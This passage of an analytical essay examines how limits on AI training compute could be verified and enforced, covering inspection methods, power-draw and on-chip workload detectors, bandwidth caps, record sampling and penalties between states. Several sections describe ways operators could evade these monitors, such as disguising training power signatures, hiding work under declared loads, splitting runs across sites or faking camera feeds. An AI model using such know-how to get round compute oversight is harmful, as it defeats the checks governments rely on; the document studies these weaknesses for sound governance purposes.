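The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and that the rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

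In one respect these powers go further than a visit to a data centre, because source code and a working model reveal more than the chips do. But they begin with a model that a company offers in Europe, so the AI Office would have no obvious place to start with a developer that trained a model secretly and never sold it there. The Office could also test a model thoroughly without anyone visiting the building where the company trained it.

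In July 2023 seven leading AI companies in the United States, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Under a voluntary promise, an outside auditor could enter a data centre only if the company agreed. An auditor hired by the company would also answer to it, whereas the Control Commission's officers answered to foreign governments.

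American export officers may be the closest thing to data centre inspectors, because their end-use checks abroad can cover AI chips. They check who has the chips but not what the chips are used to train.

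## What could inspectors see in a data centre?

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre with existing methods. Finding out what those chips have been computing is much harder. Researchers tested several ways of doing this in 2026, with promising results, but on single chips or simulated data. However good these methods become, checks at declared sites reveal nothing about undeclared sites.

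### How quickly a forbidden run can finish

If each H100-class chip again runs at 40 per cent of its peak, or about 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, training runs take this long:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

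The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 chips reach in about three days. If inspectors visited once a month, on a day the operator could not predict, and looked only at what the chips were doing at the time, they would have about a one in ten chance of arriving during the run. If the operator knew the date, the inspectors would have no chance of catching a run, and the cluster could complete up to ten between visits.

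Monthly visits work better when the limit is higher. The same cluster needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would visit nine or ten times during the run. But 100,000 chips need only a month, so inspectors would visit only once, and they would still have to recognise the work as training.

A gun factory has to keep running to keep producing guns, and an inspector who comes a month late can still find the lathes, the jigs and probably some barrels. A training run has to succeed only once, and the model it produces is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A model with 100 billion parameters (its internal numbers), at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

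Chips used to train a forbidden model may be running a permitted one for customers by the time inspectors arrive. The Control Commission struggled with German presses that could make both cartridges and kitchen utensils, but it could destroy the gauges and jigs that a factory needed to make guns. A data centre has no comparable tools for forbidden models, and destroying it would not delete copies of a model stored elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips were used for over the whole month.

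### What outsiders could see

Large data centres give off a lot of heat, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared ones. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which takes an industrial power connection. A cluster of 16, the size above which the draft agreement requires a declared site, needs about 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Satellites might help find the large cluster but would hardly help find one of 16 chips.

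Baker and colleagues list satellite images as one of the less robust ways to supplement other checks. Even a clear image of a hot building would give inspectors reason to ask questions but not proof of AI work, because climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power.

A detailed power record can also reveal AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' requests don't share such a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It needs only two readings a second from a meter on the building's power supply. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with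 a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

At that rate, a site with no forbidden training would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to watch longer before acting. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. But the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger the detector.

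Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training, because an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost varies with the number format and the data, and a power meter shows neither. An operator could run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work, and the total would look normal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. It is the smaller of these two expressions:

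- energy: h × (r₁ − r₀)/r₂ + b
- time: (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The energy used by a declared operation ranges from r₀ to r₁, a hidden operation uses at least r₂, and b allows for uncertainty about idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, and g is how much faster it might run in a simpler number format.

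For the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the researchers measured r₁ at 2.19, r₀ at 1.10 and r₂ at 0.51 picojoules. With b at about 0.26 and g at 2, the worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity, where both expressions equal 1.16. A power reading alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the worst value of everything at once. Even so, a schedule constructed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059. In a 10,000-chip cluster, that is still equivalent to 590 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks.

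### Chips, buildings and cameras

Checking chips against sales records is the most mature method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how it could work for American export controls. The company sends an inventory in advance, and inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and the export records. If 5 per cent of the listed chips were missing from a large data centre, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

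However, American export records show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are at a given site today. Labels can also be false. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

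Inspectors can also check a chip's location without travelling to it. They could name chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. They could also time a chip's response to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have built a basic version of this timing check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The timing check only works once the chip is running and connected, so it would miss a chip that disappeared on the way from the factory.

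Nuclear inspectors combine such counts into a running balance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could file confidential hardware lists modelled on the itemised inventories of nuclear material that countries send to the IAEA. The lists would cover processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips. Krawec rates this as hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

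Checks on the building's design could catch some omissions from such a list. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company provide the facility's layout or a map of its server racks before a visit. Inspectors could then look for rooms missing from the plan, or for far more power and cooling than the listed chips need. If a site had cooling for 30 megawatts but its declared chips used only 7, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation, although the operator might simply be planning to expand. Conversely, a building too small for the chips a company has bought suggests that some of them are elsewhere.

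Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips, though even a perfect recording of a server rack shows only that it stayed in place. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that one records any interference with the other. They also worry that an operator could replace a live video feed with an AI-generated one. Giving each camera its own digital identity certificate would make this harder. Laser scanners that detect movement independently would also help.

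### Limits on bandwidth

Inspectors could also try to make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow link to the outside.

The method relies on training a model requiring far more traffic between chips than answering users does. Chips that train a model together have to keep combining their adjustments to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. An ordinary training run exchanges a full set every second or so. A written answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so a slow link barely affects a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes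 to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but not to the company's code.

Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips would enforce a high compute limit much better than a low one. A group of 128 chips that never communicated with any other could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, and 10²² FLOP in just over two days. To rely on bandwidth alone, the draft agreement would need much smaller groups, which would make it harder to serve large models. Developers are also learning to train with less communication, so a bandwidth limit that is strict enough today may be too loose in a few years.

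### Usage records and re-running samples

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Inspectors could use these records to check whether there is enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden run.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, slightly less than 10 per cent of the 7.2 million that a cluster of 10,000 chips has in a 30-day month. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account convincingly for more than 90 per cent of the cluster's time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 69 million chip-hours, so even very rough records would show that it could not have taken place in that month. A low limit is therefore much harder to verify, even in a data centre that has declared everything.

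The operator writes these records, so inspectors need a way to test them. They could repeat a random sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same result. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, sets out one design:

1. Devices on the network cables (network taps) observe the data and give the inspectors short codes calculated from it. The operator keeps the data itself.
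2. The inspectors later choose some of the codes at random.
3. The operator feeds the matching data into sealed computers inside its own building, which confirm the codes and repeat the work.
4. At least three sets of computers, from different suppliers, must agree before any result comes out.

The neutral data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues would use similar codes, but companies would have to send their secrets to another site, whereas this design keeps them in the building where the work took place.

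If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1 per cent were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Sampling takes much less computation than repeating all the work, but it depends on the repeated work giving exactly the same answer.

Reproducing a computation's results exactly is difficult because computers round after each step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The replay therefore has to follow the original order of operations. Under the draft, operators would record the chip type, the software version, how they divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Its author reports reproducing results exactly in this way for a small open model.

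Cryptography may eventually make the sealed computers unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. But one system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). The calculation itself should take the same chip less than a second.

Re-running a sample also tests only the work that the operator declared. A company could describe every lawful job accurately and leave out a forbidden one. Inspectors would still need chip-hours, power readings or network data to show that the declared jobs left no capacity for a forbidden one.

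According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a network tap at the data centre's boundary would guard against the results of hidden work leaving, though it would not directly prevent the work. A forbidden model would have to pass through the tap or be carried out on a drive, past whoever was guarding the door. The tap is the closest equivalent in a data centre to the factory gate that American inspectors watched at Votkinsk, but it would not stop the operator from using the model inside.

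### Monitoring hardware and the 2026 tests

Equipment inside the chips could produce the most detailed record. A chip could, for example, keep a protected log of what it ran, or be designed not to start with unapproved software. Baker and colleagues think this equipment could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each country would have to trust that the chip's designer and manufacturer had not built in a way around it. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

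A separate device beside the chip avoids some of these problems, because companies could add it to the hardware they already have. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips that chip can communicate with. In 2024 they thought one version would take less than two years to design and test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still lists checks on chip use among the methods that need a lot of research and development first.

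Sensors on the power cable are simpler, and researchers tested two versions in 2026, each on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. Their software could tell apart training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

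The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even though each was new to it. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule to detect a brief dip in power when the model updates. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would have to run its chips for longer, giving inspectors more time to notice.

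In November, Kimpson (2026) tested the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The software learned only what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else, so inspectors using it would not have to predict how somebody might cheat. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

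If that false-alarm rate held for a probe on each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would clearly have to combine signals from many chips before alerting inspectors. The test also used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

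The more serious weakness is that the monitor learns from recordings of declared work made while the operator controls the chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during a recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

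Kimpson's software is also limited to showing that a chip did something undeclared. Undeclared test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, set off its alarm almost continuously. An alarm would therefore start an investigation, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspection, but would not prove a violation.

If governments did not trust any of this equipment, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from rival countries confirm that the hardware has no power. A shutdown would be by far the easiest measure to check, but it would end the lawful work that makes the chips valuable.

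### Undeclared sites, split runs and computing abroad

Inspectors with limited staff would probably visit sites at random. Suppose 5 of 100 declared sites are breaking the rules and inspectors visit 20 sites. The chance that they miss all five is (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96), or about 0.32, so the chance that they visit at least one is about 0.68.

The 0.68 probability of catching anyone assumes that a visit to a violating site always reveals the violation. If inspectors have no records and only a one-in-ten chance of arriving during a three-day run, the probability falls to about 0.10. Good records would therefore help more than doubling the number of visits would.

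Neither figure applies to undeclared sites, which cannot be in the sample. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding them. Scher suggests rewarding informers on the model of the American financial regulator's programme, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected.

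A developer can also divide one training run among several declared sites. Five sites with 2,000 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days if splitting the run lost no efficiency. Each site would perform only 2×10²³ FLOP, well below the banned level. The same run would take about 18 days on 100 clusters of 16 chips, and each cluster's share would be 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. In practice, slow connections between sites would waste some of the computing, though less as methods improve. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the work on each run across all sites, which they can't do if every site reports to a different authority.

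Some of those sites may be in other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They estimated that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value, a rough stand-in for computing capacity. An agreement that covered only chips on American soil would miss these American-run sites, much as the Control Commission could not inspect the German army's activities in Russia.

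The American government would have more influence over these sites than the Allies had over Lipetsk, because it could require American operators to hand over records from their foreign data centres. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. A host government that promised to enforce a compute limit on its territory, however, might find that a foreign company controlled the machines and the records.

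### Why a fixed limit weakens

Even if inspectors counted every FLOP correctly, better algorithms and data would make the limit less restrictive each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their proposed limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halved twice, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit.

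Governments could lower the limit to compensate, as the draft agreement allows, but a lower limit is harder to verify. At 10²³ FLOP, a forbidden run would take 10,000 chips about seven hours and use less than 1 per cent of their monthly chip-hours. The records would have to be about ten times as precise, and inspectors would also have to account for smaller clusters.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but data centre inspections would be a poor way to enforce this. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. About half of those improvements took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, which is half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft agreement would require anyone to declare.

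## What penalty could stand behind inspection of AI compute?

A government can order a company on its own territory to stop training a model, if it has the legal power and is willing to use it, but nobody can give such an order to the United States or China. If one of them broke the limit, the other could cut off its supply of chips or minerals, abandon the limit too, or sabotage its data centres. Most of these steps would also hurt the government that took them, and many would take longer than a short training run.

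### Stopping a company

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for the most advanced AI. He opposes a general pause but wants companies to slow down. Under the law, companies would assess the risks of each new model, outside bodies would test it, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advanced.

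Under terms quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the penalty would be a government power to block commercial releases, and also training and use inside a company, if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

In an earlier policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a power to block or deter only the *deployment* of dangerous models. That would come too late to enforce a compute limit, because a developer that broke the limit would already have the model and could use it internally, or someone could steal it.

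A government can impose a blocking order fairly easily, and can easily lift it once the company complies. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little setup time. An order also avoids a weakness of the EU's fines, which a rich company could treat as a cost of doing business.

It may not slow a company's research much, however. Anthropic recently delayed the start of its next big training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a figure several times larger would be small. To slow the research, a government would have to limit the computing power that companies use for it,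 which Lifland prefers to blocking individual models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory testing if the law covers small developers. It is weaker against a compute limit, which automatically exempts small training runs, and against the blocking power, which adds no costs for a company that the government never blocks.

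Lifland supports the blocking power but expects disputes over its use because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. A compute limit would help, since a judge can decide more easily whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP than whether it posed an unacceptable risk.

In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, does not trust companies to oversee themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he replied that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection.

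Courts could also make a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside any new law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is vital but says it is not enough on its own. One reason it falls short is that a company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

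In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But as of early December, VandeHei and Allen had no new law to report. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Stanton quotes one academic who expects the administration to veto any AI regulation and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

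Even if it had the power to block its own leading companies, the American government might hesitate to use it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A government therefore gives up much less by blocking a company if the company's foreign rival is bound by the same limit. The question is then who would enforce the limit on the rival.

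### Penalties between governments

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies to expose secret violations, but neither can stop a government that breaks the limit openly. Members would respond to such a government first with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the forbidden work. The wording is broad enough to include cyberattacks, and perhaps air strikes. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

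Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country or suppress its AI development. That seems plausible if the two are united. A violation by one of them would be much harder to deal with, because the violator and its accuser would be the only founding members of the Executive Council.

The main candidates for a penalty differ in who pays for them and how quickly they work.

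| Penalty | Who imposes it | Cost to them | Speed | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips and servicing | The few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines | Lost sales, and a customer that learns to make its own | Deliveries stop at once, but existing chips run for years | Yes, though the customer may not come back |
| Trade sanctions | Any large trading partner | Lost exports and dearer imports | Days to impose, often months or years to work | Yes |
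| Release from the limit | Each of the other parties | The dangers the limit was meant to prevent | Immediate permission, then weeks or months of training | Only partly, because the new models remain |
| Refusing to renew chip licences | Whoever holds the keys | Lost trust in the chips, and possible retaliation in kind | Hours to weeks | Yes, with a new licence |
| Loss of shared benefits | The countries that provide them | Small | Days | Yes |
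| Sabotage or attack | A state with the means | Retaliation, possibly war | Minutes for a missile, months to prepare a cyberattack | No, though the victim can rebuild |

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips is a slow penalty because the country keeps the chips it already has. If a tenth of them failed each year and none could be replaced, it would still have 73 per cent after three years. Refusing repairs, spare parts and software updates would shorten the chips' useful life, but probably not by enough to stop a training run already under way.

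The threat is also weaker if the supplier has already cut off most sales. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said that in November the best Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, Nvidia's second tier, and only with a licence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips. In the same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

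The United States could offer to relax these controls if China kept to a compute limit. Amodei, however, wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the controls in place. There are arguments for this, such as preserving the American lead, but the controls could not then deter a Chinese violation, because China would face them even if it complied.

Loss of shared benefits has the opposite problem, since it would be easy to impose but may be too weak. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members to a coalition with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could suspend that access within days and restore it just as fast. Suspension could matter a lot to a country that rents its AI infrastructure from abroad, but very little to the United States or China, which have their own.

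Release from the limit needs no joint decision, because the general law of treaties already allows one party to suspend a two-country agreement after a serious breach by the other. But a government that accepted the limit because it feared a race would have to punish the violator by joining the race. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might face this choice if they suspected a secret project. The country that was behind would also lose more from an open race than the country ahead, so the threat would deter it more.

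### Chips that need a licence

A manufacturer could build chips that run at full speed only with a valid licence, a short digital message signed with a secret key. Each licence would cover a fixed number of days or operations. When it ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. To punish a violator, the key holder would stop issuing licences for the violator's chips.

The licences would have to be short. A cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days, so a three-day licence would cover a complete forbidden run. For 100,000 chips, the licence would have to last less than seven hours. Licences that limited operations instead of days would avoid this problem, but someone would have to add up the operations across the whole cluster.

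Deciding who would hold the key is harder. China would be very unlikely to accept chips that the US government could turn off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any back doors. Requiring a signature from both governments for every chip would be more equal, but each could then shut down the other's AI in a crisis, including systems that hospitals or armed forces relied on. Chips already in use would also need replacing or modifying, and China could leave the licence requirement out of chips it made itself.

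### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers may soon face a much harsher penalty from one another, without any treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war that both would lose.

The paper argues that a government has a strong reason to stop a rival's AI project if it fears that the rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI or lose control of it. The government also has the means, since large AI projects are vulnerable to spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles. If each government expects the other to wreck such a project, neither gains by starting one. The paper says it is describing this situation, not calling for attacks. It wants governments to manage the situation, for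 example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas in a race each speeds up because the other does, but its first objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that bombing comes last in their scheme, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and that the fear of escalation is also what would discourage the dangerous project.

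*Against racing to AGI* also raises a problem with that reply. If AI improves surveillance and computer security, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government would then have to choose between ignoring a dangerous project and bombing a nuclear-armed rival. Stronger defences take time to build, so the other side might see them coming, but that would tempt it to strike before they were finished. Deliberately keeping data centres vulnerable would preserve the milder options, but it would also leave AI models open to theft by criminals and others.

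*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if both sides had enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Inspection could supply the visibility, and might stop a government from attacking a harmless project by mistake. But a register of chip locations would also serve as a list of targets, which gives governments another reason to keep it incomplete.

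The same paper lists precedents including Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. These show that governments carry out such attacks, but they are weaker evidence that the threat would deter a major power in peacetime, because Germany was already at war with the saboteurs and Iran could not respond on the same scale. The best-known cyberattack on Iran, Stuxnet, destroyed roughly a thousand machines for enriching uranium, and Iran replaced them.

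Sabotage is also a poor penalty for breaching a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have it in mind for projects that could upset the balance of power. Hardly any government would risk war because a rival had trained a model slightly above the limit, and the rival would know this.

### Sanctions that come back automatically

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection. In return, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The negotiators had to plan for later Iranian violations, when Russia or China might veto new sanctions. Their answer, in Security Council Resolution 2231, became known as "snapback":

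1. A country in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

A veto normally protects the accused country from sanctions. Under snapback, Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief. As in Cologne, disagreement left the penalty in force, although in Iran's case somebody had to start the process.

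Britain, France and Germany used this power on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. They had for years accused Iran of exceeding its limits. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed a week later, also with four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

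The effect on inspection was discouraging. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. On 9 September, twelve days after the European notice, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. After the sanctions returned, Iranian officials said the Cairo agreement no longer applied. Iran formally ended it in November, when the agency's board demanded more information. Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites that autumn, but not into the bombed ones where much of the uranium probably was.

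Iran offered access while it could still hope to avoid the sanctions and withdrew the offer once they were in place. The bombing complicates this evidence, because Iran also feared that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so nobody can observe what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

Snapback had two further weaknesses. Russia and China declared it invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, which reduced the damage to Iran. The sanctions were also hard to remove, because lifting them would require a new Council resolution that any permanent member could veto, so Iran could not be sure that complying would bring relief.

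An AI agreement could apply the same idea to something smaller and easier to restore, such as permission to import chips, which could lapse every three months unless inspectors confirmed that they had completed their visits. The draft by Scher and colleagues already works this way at declared sites, where large runs need the inspectors' approval. But such rules work only while the host government enforces them, because a government that has decided to break the agreement can tell the operator to leave the chips on.

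### Can a penalty arrive in time?

The Allies had months to argue about Germany because an army takes months or years to rebuild. The table shows how much computing a cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips could do in the time several procedures take, again running at 40 per cent of its peak.

| Procedure | Length | Training possible in that time, as a multiple of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the draft agreement, from complaint to entry | At least 6 days | 2 |
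| Iran snapback, from notice to sanctions | 30 days | 10 |
| General inspection of 1924, from its start to the decision to stay in Cologne | About 16 weeks | 38 |
| American end-use checks, from request to the harsher export listing | At least 120 days | 41 |
| General inspection of 1924, from its start to the detailed demands of June 1925 | About 38 weeks | 93 |

The six days leave out the time the Executive Council would need to agree on the visit and then on a penalty.

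No penalty on this list could reliably interrupt a three-day training run. Fear of a later penalty could still deter a government from starting one, but a violator would keep the trained model while others decided how to respond, and even after the penalty was imposed. In the deterrence model, preventing a violation therefore requires a larger or more certain penalty.

The mismatch is worst for smaller training runs, which probably matter least. Developers have trained many models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and one more would seldom change the balance between countries. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, long enough for a snapback procedure and several rounds of negotiation. Better algorithms will shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so after two years a nine-month run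 could take about a month.

Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place may give other countries too little time to react if a government breaks out of the agreement. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but everyone would also lose the permitted uses of AI. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips and hope that strong verification and political will are enough.

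### What can the United States and China threaten?

The trade war of 2025 is probably the best recent evidence of what the United States and China can do to each other. In April the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and some carmakers had to pause production. In May the two governments agreed to cut the new tariffs for 90 days, to 30 per cent on Chinese goods and 10 per cent on American goods.

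Both sides could impose serious penalties within days, and could also reverse them. But the costs were so high that both soon looked for a way out. Such tariffs could perhaps back a compute limit credibly through a few weeks or months of pressure, but would be less credible in a dispute that lasted years. Neither country could impose on the other anything like the Allied occupation of the Rhineland.

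The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about limits. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

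The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to inspect, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation.

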